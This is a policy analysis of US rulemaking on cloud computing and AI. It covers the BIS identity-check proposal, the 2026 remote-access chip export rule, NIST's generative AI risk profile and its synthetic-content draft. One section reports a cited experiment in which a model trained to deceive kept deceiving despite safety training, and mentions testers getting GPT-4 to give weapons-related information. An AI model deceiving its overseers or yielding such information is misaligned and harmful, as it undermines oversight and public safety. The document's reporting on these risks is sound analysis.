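Suppose a start-up in Nairobi wants to train a model that finds flaws in software. It rents processors from a Kenyan company, which rents them from an American cloud provider. The Kenyan company is a foreign reseller, and the start-up is its customer.

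Before opening the account, the reseller takes the start-up's name, principal place of business, country of incorporation, contact details and payment details, and asks who owns the company. One founder has 60% of the shares, an investor has 30% and a second founder has 10%. The first founder and the investor count as owners because each holds more than 25%. The second founder counts only if she exercises substantial control, which she may well do if she runs the business. BIS asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean. The reseller might then check the company's registration and the owners' passports, though BIS did not prescribe a method.

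The American provider doesn't have to check the start-up, but it has to make sure the reseller does. If the provider receives evidence that the reseller is neglecting the checks, it must take steps to close the reseller's account. Once it knows the reseller has not fixed the problem, it has 30 days to end the relationship. The start-up could then lose access to its processors even though its own identity documents were valid.

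Suppose the start-up signs an agreement for a training run on 1 March, and the planned model meets the technical conditions. The reseller must report to the American provider by 16 March, and the provider must file the report with Commerce by 31 March. The report identifies the start-up and gives the estimated number of computing operations, the start and finish dates, and the type of AI chip. It also covers how securely the trained parameters will be stored and any serious security breaches in the past four years. The reseller would presumably have to ask the start-up for some of this, because a company that rents out processors does not normally know how its customers protect their models.

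If the start-up had planned a smaller model and enlarged it halfway through, the transaction would become reportable when the reseller had reason to believe the larger model met the conditions.

### What BIS accepted from the 2021 comments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already consulted the public on the identity checks and special measures through an advance notice in September 2021. When BIS announced the 2024 proposal, it credited "many of the public comments" it had received, and in two cases it gave enough detail to show what had changed.

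The commenters who discussed the term "US person" argued that it should not include foreign subsidiaries, because Trump's order concerned American services. In response, BIS stated that a foreign subsidiary was not a US provider. BIS also decided not to make providers collect and verify national identification numbers, which, "based on public feedback", it considered too burdensome and unnecessary to establish someone's identity. BIS credited the comments for both changes, which were modest and made the rule easier for providers.

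It is less clear whether the comments led to the program's flexible design. Commenters had asked for a risk-based approach, and BIS proposed one, but Trump's order had already directed Commerce to consider different types of accounts and avoid an undue burden on providers. Many commenters also hoped that companies following good security practices could avoid the compliance costs, and the order had already suggested such an exemption. BIS may well have written both provisions without the comments.

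BIS rejected some requests to narrow the rule. A number of commenters wanted it to apply only to the services that hackers used most, but BIS kept what it called an "expansive" definition. It also refused to exclude small companies as a category, arguing that attackers could use even a small provider to reach the wider network.

BIS wrote that it had tried to make the rule consistent with national and international privacy obligations, reasoning that the information was either unprotected or covered by an exception. It did not say which exceptions applied. Some commenters had also warned that clever attackers would avoid the identity checks. BIS summarised this objection but did not directly answer it, and unsurprisingly it was raised again in 2024.

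### The comments of April 2024

The second consultation drew far more interest than the first. The law firm Akin Gump counted 522 submissions (*Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2024). The trade associations that filed comments included NetChoice (2024), which represents online businesses, and BSA (2024). Some commenters wanted Commerce to drop the disclosure requirements, while others wanted the rule to cover fewer products and providers.

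The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include major cloud providers, objected to nearly every part of the proposal. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) first argued that the rule was unlawfully broad. According to CCIA, providers would have to examine every customer to find the foreign ones, even though the emergency powers law does not cover transactions among Americans. CCIA also argued that by covering content delivery networks, proxies and domain name resolution, BIS was indirectly regulating the flow of information, which Congress had expressly barred presidents from using that law to do.

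BIS could have resolved the second objection fairly easily by removing those services from the definition. The first is harder to accommodate because any rule about foreign customers requires some way of telling who is foreign. If CCIA were right, almost no version of the identity check would survive. A court might have accepted a brief question about nationality but not the collection and storage of detailed records on Americans. BIS weakened its position by being inconsistent about what to ask American customers.

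#### Cost and lost customers

BIS estimated that the proposed rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would cover. It could not quantify the benefits. It estimated the government's own costs at $409,200, but the numbers it gave multiply to $1,023,000.

BIS expected identification, verification and record-keeping to take an employee about 20 minutes per customer. CCIA pointed out that several cloud companies give away security services that small businesses and charities rely on, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. It warned that providers would stop offering many of these services if they had to pay for the new checks. The argument is plausible because BIS had deliberately included free services in the proposed rule, and 20 minutes of staff time is a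 lot to spend on a customer who pays nothing. Larger providers could perhaps automate much of the work.

Some commenters also feared that honest AI developers would move to foreign cloud companies to escape the identity checks, according to Akin Gump. Feldgoise and Dohmen, two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar point about the AI reports in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, but they expected malicious developers to leave as well. If so, American companies would lose business and the government would learn nothing about the developers it worried about most.

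#### Privacy and conflict with foreign law

CCIA argued on privacy grounds that a company cannot lose data it never collected. Some providers had designed their services to hold as little customer information as possible, and the rule would push them to collect more. A provider operating in the European Union would have to reconcile the checks with the EU's general privacy law, which limits companies to the personal data they need. In the United States, it would have to deal with sixteen state privacy laws.

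CCIA also saw a tension between the Commerce proposal and a rulemaking the Justice Department had begun in March 2024 to keep hostile countries from obtaining large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. Under the Commerce proposal, providers would collect large amounts of such data, and foreign governments might demand access to the part held by resellers in their countries. CCIA added that those governments could copy the American rule and use it to identify dissidents or journalists.

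CCIA was speaking for companies that would have to pay for the checks. BIS had tried to limit the danger by proposing to require providers to restrict access to the records and protect them through methods such as encryption, but those protections would not prevent a reseller's own government from ordering it to hand the records over.

#### Responsibility for resellers

An American provider would also have had to enforce the rule on its foreign resellers, which it did not control. BIS assumed that about half of American providers had at least one foreign reseller, but it could not estimate the total number of resellers because providers kept this secret. It estimated that teaching a provider's resellers about the rule would take about three weeks of a manager's time. It also asked commenters about the contractual difficulty of ending a relationship with a reseller within 30 days, which suggests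 that it expected this to cause problems.

CCIA objected that resellers would have to collect information even on customers who used machines outside the United States. BIS included resellers because a hacker could otherwise avoid an American provider's questions by going through one.

#### The vague AI trigger

Commenters offered BIS several alternative definitions of a "large AI model". Feldgoise and Dohmen separated the question of which capabilities matter from the question of how large a model must be to count. For size, they recommended a threshold of computing power that BIS would adjust over time. This would have made the rule much easier to follow, because a cloud company knows how many processors a customer has rented and for how long, but usually can't tell whether the customer's model will be good at finding software flaws.

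They also made the more basic complaint that BIS had not clearly explained what risk it hoped to address by monitoring AI training. Without that explanation, it is difficult to know where to set the threshold. For example, Commerce should have focused on the largest models if it wanted to follow the general progress of foreign AI, but smaller models might have mattered more if it wanted to catch criminals building hacking tools.

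#### Would identity checks stop determined attackers?

CCIA thought identity checks would not stop attackers, who can disguise their location, take over someone else's account or use a stolen identity. It cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had warned in a report that such checks might enlarge the market for false identities. It also cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that worked through routers and other devices it had broken into, and so did not need to rent servers and pass a cloud company's checks.

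The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It shared the government's aim but thought the proposal's deficiencies would make the rule ineffective.

Feldgoise and Dohmen called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations. They advised BIS to work out the details of the checks with providers and to delay the AI reports until allied countries had agreed to adopt similar rules. They also wanted the allies to harmonise their identity checks, since BIS has no jurisdiction over foreign cloud companies.

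Neither side had much data. BIS admitted that it could not say how many attacks exploited rented servers, and the example of Volt Typhoon shows only that some attackers have other methods. Identity checks could be worthwhile even if they don't stop the best hackers. They could hinder less skilled ones, and a false identity may still leave investigators a payment record or an internet address to follow. Whether these benefits would justify the expense depends on how many attackers are less skilled, and BIS had no estimate of that.

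CCIA wanted the abuse deterrence program, which BIS had offered as the route to an exemption, to become the main approach, because security staff could then concentrate on suspicious behaviour instead of paperwork. But it thought few companies would apply for the exemption as drafted. BIS had set no deadline for the Secretary's decision and provided no warning, appeal or grace period if the Secretary revoked an exemption. A company that relied on one could suddenly be legally required to have an identification program it lacked. CCIA also complained that BIS gave no meaningful guidance on how to apply. That complaint was less fair, since the draft described the program in some detail and listed the factors the Secretary would consider.

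### What became of the proposal

Akin Gump expected the Bureau of Industry and Security to issue a final rule, but none appears to have followed. In February 2026, the website FR Tracker showed no final rule matched to the proposal, but its entry was incomplete, so this is weak evidence. It is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal or still has it pending in the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned regulations.

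Even after the revocation of Biden's order, BIS could have finalized the identity-check requirement, the part of the proposed rule that Feldgoise and Dohmen had recommended keeping. If BIS ever did so, the result would count as a change that matched their recommendation.

Instead, BIS addressed rented computing through export controls. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 policy statement on companies that supply advanced chips to cloud providers. BIS told these suppliers to treat it as a warning sign if a provider would use the chips to train AI models for companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, because the models might serve weapons programs or military intelligence. In January 2026, BIS set conditions for certain chip exports to China, including a requirement that the recipient screen its customers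 to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS intended these measures to keep Chinese companies from using powerful AI chips that they were not allowed to buy, whereas the purpose of the 2024 proposal was to identify hackers.

Renting computing power abroad offered Chinese companies a way around the ban on advanced chips. In October 2023, BIS prohibited exports of these chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" based in China or Macau. BIS did not expressly say whether this covered a data center that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies appeared to be free to rent time on chips abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of the chips.

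BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026 and scheduled it for publication in the Federal Register on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect on publication, before BIS receives comments. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the comment deadline as 19 January 2027. The 60-day comment period would end on 18 January, but that is a federal holiday.

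#### The threshold

A company needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center will give a restricted company access to more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance". A restricted company is one that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau, China or another country on the American arms-embargo list. The computing power can be in one data center or in several linked ones.

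BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can perform, in trillions per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16,000 gives 750 chips, the figure reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent a few hundred H100s abroad without triggering this particular control.

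#### What foreign data centers must check

An exporter must keep records of how the data center checks its customers, including whether a restricted company directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center does not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping.

The control also applies to chips already abroad. A data center that once served only local customers may need a license if it later rents enough computing power to a Chinese company. Data centers already serving restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a license or risk losing access to future exports, according to The Vanguard USA. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

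In the same rule, BIS required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licenses that the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and BIS had announced it would not enforce.

#### How it differs from the 2024 proposal

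| | Cloud customer rule (2024) | Remote-access rule (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | American cloud providers, who must also supervise their foreign resellers | Companies that supply advanced chips, and data centers that hold them abroad |
| Which customers matter | All foreign customers | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
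| What triggers it | An account, or the training of a large model useful in cyberattacks | Access to more than 12,000,000 units of processing performance |
| What follows | Identity checks, records and reports | A license requirement |
| When the public comments | Before a final rule | After the rule takes effect |

The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule also have different legal bases. According to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024), BIS planned to keep the 2024 proposal separate from the export control regulations. The 2026 rule is part of those regulations and depends on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

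The two rules cover different customers. The Nairobi start-up would have had to identify itself under the 2024 proposal, but the 2026 rule does not apply to it unless, for example, it has a Chinese parent. A Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian data center needs a license under the 2026 rule because the chips are subject to American export controls. The 2024 proposal would not have applied to that arrangement if no American cloud provider were involved.

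This partly addresses the warning that American rules would drive customers to foreign cloud companies, since BIS can regulate many of those companies through the chips they use. The 2026 threshold is also a measurable amount of computing power, the kind of test Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted for AI reports. But BIS was pursuing a different aim under a different law, so the similarity is weak evidence that the 2024 comments had any effect.

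#### The Remote Access Security Act and the question of authority

BIS may face a legal challenge to the 2026 rule because of its earlier advice. It had long told cloud companies that export controls did not cover providing computing power, since the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export control law to remote access. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which still described the bill as proposed, inferred that BIS had thought it needed new authority from Congress.

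BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, according to the National Law Review. That would make both past and future rentals illegal, although many companies had understood the law differently. BIS can point out that the 2026 rule attaches conditions to the chips, which are plainly goods, and that it has always controlled how buyers may use them. But BIS also supported a bill to ban the rentals, which will be harder to explain if it considered them already illegal.

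In the announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue it. BIS may therefore have had its own doubts about the rule. Companies have until January 2027 to comment, but they already have to comply.

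## The generative AI risk profile, from draft to final

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), numbered NIST AI 600-1, was one of the four drafts that NIST posted on 29 April 2024. It lists the risks of generative AI and suggests ways to manage them. NIST released the final version under the same title on 26 July 2024, less than eight weeks after the comment period ended.

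### Four functions and twelve risks

The profile applies NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, to generative AI. In the framework, NIST divides the work of handling AI risks into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies and decide who is responsible for what.
- **Map:** work out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test the system and keep track of the risks.
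- **Manage:** act on the risks, respond to incidents and switch the system off if necessary.

Each function has numbered subcategories. Govern 1.1, for example, is about understanding the law. In the profile, NIST lists suggested actions under some of the subcategories and labels each action with the risks it addresses.

NIST's public working group on generative AI concentrated on four subjects: governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). NIST built most of the profile's actions around those subjects, which is why provenance comes up so often in a guide to generative AI as a whole.

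NIST listed 12 risks in both the draft and the final version. Eight kept their names: confabulation, data privacy, human-AI configuration (such as people trusting a system too much), information integrity, information security, intellectual property, obscene or abusive content, and value chain and component integration (problems with data or models bought from other companies). NIST renamed the other four, including those that cover CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) weapons and homogenization, which means that a model's outputs are too much alike.

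| Draft, April 2024 | Final, July 2024 |
|---|---|
| CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
| Environmental | Environmental Impacts |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization |

### Confabulation as an example

Confabulation, better known as hallucination, is false content that a model presents confidently. NIST gave the example of a model that summarises a patient's records incorrectly, leading a doctor to misdiagnose the patient.

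Suppose a hospital is considering such a model and follows the final profile. Under Govern, it sets a minimum performance standard that the model must meet before approval. Under Measure, it checks the sources the model cites and tests the model in realistic conditions, rather than judging its reliability from a few impressive answers. Under Manage, it records errors and near misses, and retrains or retires the model if its performance falls outside the agreed limits.

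NIST labelled 18 actions in the final version with confabulation: three under Govern, ten under Measure, five under Manage and none under Map. One action under Map, to fact-check what the system generates, is obviously relevant, but NIST labelled it only with information integrity. This matters a little because NIST planned to let organisations search the actions online by risk, and a hospital that searched for confabulation would miss the advice on fact-checking.

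### Who commented

NIST listed 82 submissions on the draft. Nine came from organisations that focus on severe AI risks, including GovAI, the model-testing group METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That is about one in nine, compared with about one in 24 for the request for information. Other commenters included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, the National Fair Housing Alliance and, in a joint submission, Tennessee's attorney general and 13 states.

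The list is incomplete. It omits the Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, which reports that it submitted comments on 29 May (PSC, 2024). It also omits OpenPolicy, a company that helps businesses take part in policymaking, which dated its letter 2 June (OpenPolicy, 2024).

Four drafts were open for comment at once, so some organisations had to choose which to address. PSC commented only on the profile and the global standards plan. SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industry, focused on the same two.

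Not every commenter wanted a change. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, written for a digital-rights group, Garcia (2024) strongly supported NIST's "consensus-driven, open, transparent, multi-stakeholder approach". NIST had described the working group as consensus-driven in the draft, but it deleted that word from the final version without giving a reason. Consensus was always unlikely in a process involving software companies, civil liberties groups and people worried about losing control of AI.

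### A shorter list without priorities

NIST cut the number of suggested actions by about half. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* puts the draft's total at over 400, which is plausible because the first 40 pages contain 270 and the tables continue for another 22 pages. The final version has 212. Actions under Govern fell from 122 to 58, and those under Map from 79 to 39.

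Some of the deleted actions, such as tying a system's expected behaviour to "trustworthy characteristics", were too vague to be much use. NIST merged others. The comments probably contributed to the cut, but NIST had already asked in the draft whether it could combine or condense actions, so it may have intended to shorten the list anyway.

The draft did set priorities in one way. NIST marked some subcategories as "foundational", meaning that organisations should treat the actions in them as the minimum. But it marked so many that the label did little to set priorities. Under Govern and Map, 155 of the 201 actions, or about three-quarters, belonged to foundational subcategories.

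NIST removed the label from the final version without replacing it. A company now has fewer actions to read but no indication of which to do first. NIST suggests that organisations allocate resources according to how likely and severe a harm is in their own case. There is a good argument for this, since a hospital and a company that makes image generators should start with different actions. But for a small business with no AI specialist, deciding which of the 212 actions are relevant may be the hardest part, and a short list of basic steps would have helped.

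### What developers do and what buyers do

NIST did not really settle how developers and deployers should divide responsibility in either version of the profile, though it had asked about this in its request for information. In both versions, it warned that an action for developers might not be relevant to deployers. It also listed the kinds of work involved, such as "AI Development" or "AI Deployment", for each subcategory rather than for each action.

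This sometimes pairs an action with kinds of work that don't fit it. In the final version, NIST suggests documenting a model's architecture, training algorithms and optimization objectives. A hospital that rents a model from OpenAI doesn't have the information to do this. Yet the kinds of work NIST lists for that subcategory include deployment and end users but not development. NIST does caution that not every kind of work applies to every action, so a sensible reader would ignore the mismatch, but then the labels are of little help to the people who most need them.

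The final version is more useful on the narrower question of how far a buyer can rely on a vendor's tests, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had raised in February. NIST advises buyers to read the documentation published with a third-party model, and to reassess the risks if they plan to use the model for something the original tests did not cover. This implies that a buyer can rely on the vendor's tests to some extent, though NIST does not say when those tests are good enough.

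### Audits and training data

The change that most clearly matches a developer request concerns audits. BSA had asked NIST to revise its recommendations on independent audits. In the final version, NIST replaced "audits" almost everywhere:

- Where it had recommended "independent audits or assessments" to strengthen oversight, it now recommended "independent evaluations or assessments", in proportion to the risks.
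- "Independent external audits" became "independent external evaluations".
- Contracts with suppliers no longer needed "audit clauses", only clauses that let the customer evaluate the supplier's processes.
- Periodic audits of AI-generated content for privacy risks became periodic monitoring.

NIST did not explain the substitution, so BSA's influence is unproven, but the change is too consistent to be accidental. It matters in practice because an audit usually means that someone independent checks a company against a standard and reports the result, whereas "evaluation" can describe almost any test. NIST still wanted some evaluations to be independent, and it kept its advice that the people who run red-teaming and similar exercises should not be directly involved in developing the same model. However, they could still be colleagues of the model's developers, which falls well short of the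 independence that Apollo Research had asked for in February.

BSA had also asked NIST to tailor its advice on red-teaming. It is harder to say whether NIST did, because in the draft it had already advised organisations to identify the situations where red-teaming would be most useful.

It also asked NIST to enable developers to make full legal use of training data, including copyrighted data. In the draft, NIST had told companies to use trusted sources that were "licensed or open source". In the final version, NIST asked them to examine whether their use of proprietary data complies with the law. This is friendlier to developers, because a company that considers its training fair use under copyright law can now train on unlicensed books without going against NIST's advice.

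NIST also removed a passage about AI developers using journalism without paying for it, and another about generative AI weakening people's incentive to create new work. But it did not endorse BSA's position. It noted that the courts were still debating how copyright applies to generative AI, and it kept the advice to prepare for infringement claims. Three music-industry associations had also commented on the draft, and presumably did not want NIST to make unlicensed training easier.

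### Severe risks and the evidence test

The biggest substantive change is in the risks NIST was willing to consider. In the draft, NIST included misalignment under human-AI configuration, warning that developers might accidentally give a system the wrong goals and that systems might behave deceptively. It described an experiment in which researchers taught a model to deceive and then found that standard safety techniques did not stop the deception.

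MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024) asked NIST to go further and give misalignment its own category. NIST instead deleted the experiment and removed misalignment and deception from the definition of human-AI configuration, leaving only a passing reference to misalignment in an appendix. It also narrowed the whole document to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base", which excludes speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

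Some limit of this kind makes sense in guidance for ordinary organisations. A bank that wants to use a chatbot cannot do much about a danger that may appear in some future model. The experiment was also fairly weak evidence of the danger that worried MIRI, because it suggested that deception can survive safety training, but not that a model would become deceptive without someone teaching it. And MIRI defined misalignment to include any behaviour that does not align with human expectations, which is so broad that a simple wrong answer could qualify.

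But NIST did not apply the evidence test evenly. It kept chemical and biological weapons on the list, even though the studies it cited had found that language models gave an attacker minimal help beyond a search engine. The section on these weapons begins "In the future". If NIST could include weapons because of a danger that existing models did not yet pose, it could have included deception for the same reason. The difference does not come from Biden's order either, which named both weapons and escape from human control as examples of serious risk.

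#### Milder description, stronger advice

NIST also toned down its description of the weapons risk. The final version omits the draft's report that testers had persuaded GPT-4 to give general information about unconventional weapons, including vulnerable targets and companies that could help build a weapon. NIST replaced the draft's statement that the spread of these abilities "should be carefully monitored" with an observation that monitoring would improve assessments of the risk.

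To support its view that language models offered attackers little help, NIST added a link to OpenAI's experiment with biology experts and students, which the draft's section on weapons had not cited. OpenAI had described the experiment in its February response to NIST, so the added citation matches OpenAI's comment, but NIST's staff could also easily have found the study on OpenAI's website.

The actions moved in the other direction. Under Govern, NIST added advice to:

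- plan, before developing a highly capable model, how to test it for abilities related to weapons and cyberattacks
- prepare to halt development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk
- involve national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks
- protect whistleblowers who report serious dangers to the public

Of these additions, only whistleblowing had appeared in the draft's Govern tables, in a brief mention of companies' existing policies. The first two additions resemble the release rules that Schuett and colleagues at GovAI had proposed in February. GovAI also commented on this draft, but NIST did not credit GovAI or anyone else with these changes.

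One weapons-related action became weaker. In the draft, NIST asked companies to have policies ensuring that their training data contained no weapons information. In the final version, it asked for "reasonable measures" to review the data and remove such information "where appropriate". This is more realistic, because much ordinary chemistry and biology could count as weapons information, but it lets each company decide what to remove.

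### Discrimination and harmful content

In the draft, NIST combined hate speech and bias into one risk under the heading of toxicity, which it defined as "negative, disrespectful, or unreasonable" content. That definition is broad enough that it would cover a harsh restaurant review. In the final version, NIST dropped the term and moved hateful content to the category for dangerous and violent material, so that the bias category could focus on unfair treatment.

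NIST also strengthened the definition of bias. The draft definition included stereotypes and worse performance for some groups or for languages other than English. NIST added the amplification of "historical, societal, and systemic biases" in the final version and named discrimination as a possible result. It also added racial minorities and people with disabilities to the draft's statement that image generators underrepresent women when asked for pictures of chief executives or judges.

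In a new footnote, however, NIST observed that people disagree about when a difference between groups counts as a harm, and it chose examples in which someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI system. A lending model might approve more applicants of every race than the bank's staff used to, but wrongly reject black applicants twice as often as white ones. Many people would call that model discriminatory, but it would not make a good example by NIST's standard because no group is worse off than before. The footnote probably has little practical effect, because NIST used this standard only to choose examples. In the actions themselves, NIST tells organisations to compare groups directly, through measures such as demographic parity (whether each group receives a favourable result equally often).

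The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) objected more broadly to how NIST organised the risks. It wanted NIST to treat them as extensions of the general AI risks in the framework and of the types of harm EPIC uses in its own work, and to focus more on who is harmed and how. This would have made it easier to see, for instance, that a chatbot's false accusation and a face-recognition system's false match can hurt someone in the same way.

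NIST kept its separate list but now said explicitly that the framework's existing advice applies to generative AI too. It also put one possible grouping in a footnote: technical failures, misuse by people, and effects on society. Data privacy falls into all three groups, which may be why NIST did not organise the document that way.

The advice on sexual abuse material became stricter. In the draft, NIST asked for policies restricting the use of generative AI to create it. In the final version, NIST asked for "policies and mechanisms to prevent" systems from generating it, which puts more of the responsibility on whoever builds or runs the system.

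### The requests beside the final text

The table compares requests with what NIST published. "Taken up" means only that the published text matches the request. NIST credited public comments in general but did not link any of these changes to a commenter.

| Request | From | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the advice on independent audits | BSA | Mostly refers to evaluations instead | Taken up |
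| Enable full legal use of training data, including copyrighted data | BSA | Drops the advice to use licensed or open-source data, but asks companies to check that their use is lawful | Partly taken up |
| Include new terms in the glossary | PSC | No glossary in the document, but a promise to publish one online | Partly taken up |
| Align the profile with the framework | PSC | Links each risk to the framework's qualities of trustworthy AI, but still has no actions for some subcategories | Partly taken up |
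| Treat the risks as extensions of general AI risks | EPIC | Keeps a separate list, but confirms that the framework's general advice applies | Partly taken up |
| Build on EPIC's types of harm | EPIC | Does not use them to organise the risks | Not taken up |
| Add a category for misalignment | MIRI | No category, and less on the subject than in the draft | Not taken up |

NIST did refer to commenters on one point, writing in a footnote to the final version that "some commenters" had objected to the word "hallucination" because it makes software sound human. But NIST had made the same objection in the draft, so this round of comments cannot have given it the idea.

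### The revision of the underlying framework

The profile remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's order. NIST's catalogue entry, updated in April 2026, still cites it as Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) and lists no later edition.

The framework on which the profile is based is less secure. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan did not mention the profile, but the same policy would affect several parts of it. The profile's information integrity category is largely about misinformation and disinformation. The profile also recommends demographically diverse teams under the Map function and discusses carbon emissions under environmental impacts. The effect on the bias section is harder to predict, because discrimination is illegal in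 many settings regardless of what an administration thinks of diversity programs.

In June 2026, NIST's page on its AI Risk Management Framework carried the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised" but still offered the 2023 version for download. NIST had begun another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure, and released a concept note for it on 7 April 2026.

Even a revision that left the 12 risks unchanged could create work for the profile's users. NIST numbered every action by the subcategories of the 2023 framework, so if it deletes or renumbers those subcategories, it will have to update the profile or leave companies with codes that no longer match the framework.

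## The drafts on synthetic content, secure development and global standards

NIST released three other drafts with the generative AI profile on 29 April 2024. It finished two of them, on secure software development and on global standards, on 26 July, the same day as the profile. It did not approve the final version of the third, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), numbered NIST AI 100-4, until 18 November.

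At least five organisations commented on all three drafts: BSA, the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, the AI safety company Conjecture, DistributedApps.ai, and M3AAWG, an industry association that works against spam and other online abuse. Most others commented on one or two.

### Who commented on synthetic content

NIST lists at least 48 submissions on the synthetic content draft, many of them from organisations with a commercial or advocacy interest in it. Commenters included C2PA, the coalition whose metadata standard OpenAI had adopted; Adobe, which uses the same standard in its Firefly image generator; and Truepic, which sells tools for authenticating photographs. Digimarc and Verance, which sell watermarking technology, and Pindrop, which detects synthetic voices, also commented. Each of the main techniques in the draft therefore had at least one vendor among the commenters.

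The three music-industry associations again filed a joint comment. Thorn, which builds technology against child sexual abuse, also commented, as did the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the children's charity Plan International USA. The privacy groups included EPIC, the World Privacy Forum and the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (2024). WITNESS, which helps people use video to document human rights abuses, had answered NIST's request in February but is not on the list of commenters for this draft.

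The final version contains almost no evidence of what these groups achieved. NIST wrote that the document "reflects public feedback and consultations with diverse stakeholders", but that sentence was already in the draft, so it can't refer to comments on the draft. Where the new text matches what a commenter wanted, the match doesn't show that the comment led to the change.

### Provenance metadata

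A file's metadata can record when a camera took a picture and which program edited it. Anyone who can edit the file can usually edit the metadata too, so the record proves little unless it has a digital signature, which makes tampering detectable.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flood, and the camera records the time and place. Software in the camera computes a short code from the picture and the record together, then uses a secret key to turn the code into a signature. A newspaper can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed a pixel or the date, the check fails.

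The newspaper also has to know whose key it is. A company called a certificate authority checks the owner's identity and issues a certificate, much as it does for websites. C2PA was compiling a list of authorities that its users could trust by default. Its system also lets editing programs add signed entries, which give the newspaper a history of the picture.

The record often gets lost because platforms strip metadata from uploads. Keeping a copy in an outside database could solve this, because software could find the record again by computing the picture's fingerprint. However, NIST noted that such databases were not yet widespread. Plain text is even harder to handle, because copying words from one document to another leaves the metadata behind.

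A record that survives can still be misleading. The camera's clock may be wrong, or its built-in AI may have altered the picture before the camera signed it. A camera that works offline has to store its secret key internally, where a thief might extract it. Malicious software can show the user one file and sign another. An attacker who breaks into a certificate authority can obtain a valid certificate in someone else's name.

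NIST explained the limits of signatures much more clearly in the final version. In the draft, it wrote that a signature could provide confidence about the contents of the metadata. In the final version, it compared signing to notarization and stated that a signature cannot verify that the metadata is accurate. The newspaper learns only that the holder of a certain key vouched for the record. A reader who sees the word "verified" beside a photograph is likely to take it to mean "true", so this is probably the most useful correction in the report.

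NIST scrutinized C2PA itself more closely in the final version. In the draft, NIST had mentioned it briefly in the discussion of metadata as one of the bodies writing specifications. NIST now pointed out that the main evaluation of C2PA's specification so far was C2PA's own. It suggested threat evaluations and red-teaming, reported that some outside experts had concerns about security and complexity, and described a newer alternative called SEAL. C2PA and at least two companies that support its standard had commented on the draft, but they seem unlikely to have asked for this scrutiny.

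#### Privacy and the people who take the pictures

A record of where and when someone filmed a protest helps a newspaper trust the footage, but it may also help the police find the person who filmed it. NIST warned in the draft that metadata could put vulnerable people's privacy at risk, and added in the final version that leaks could "in extreme cases, enable human rights abuses". WITNESS's users face this kind of danger, but any of the privacy groups could equally have raised it.

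C2PA recommends that software record metadata only when the user has opted in, but software companies are free to ignore the recommendation. If the metadata points to a web address for further details, whoever runs that address can also see who looks them up.

Freelancers and eyewitnesses are less likely than large media organisations to have the right software or a certificate in their own name. If editors come to expect signed pictures, they may doubt the people closest to the event.

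### Watermarks

Because a watermark is part of the content, it can survive when a platform strips the metadata. A simple covert watermark for images changes the last binary digit of certain pixels, which alters their colour too little for anyone to notice. It is easy to destroy, since saving the image in a compressed format may scramble those digits. Sturdier methods spread a pattern across the whole image. One hides the pattern in the random noise that an image generator starts from.

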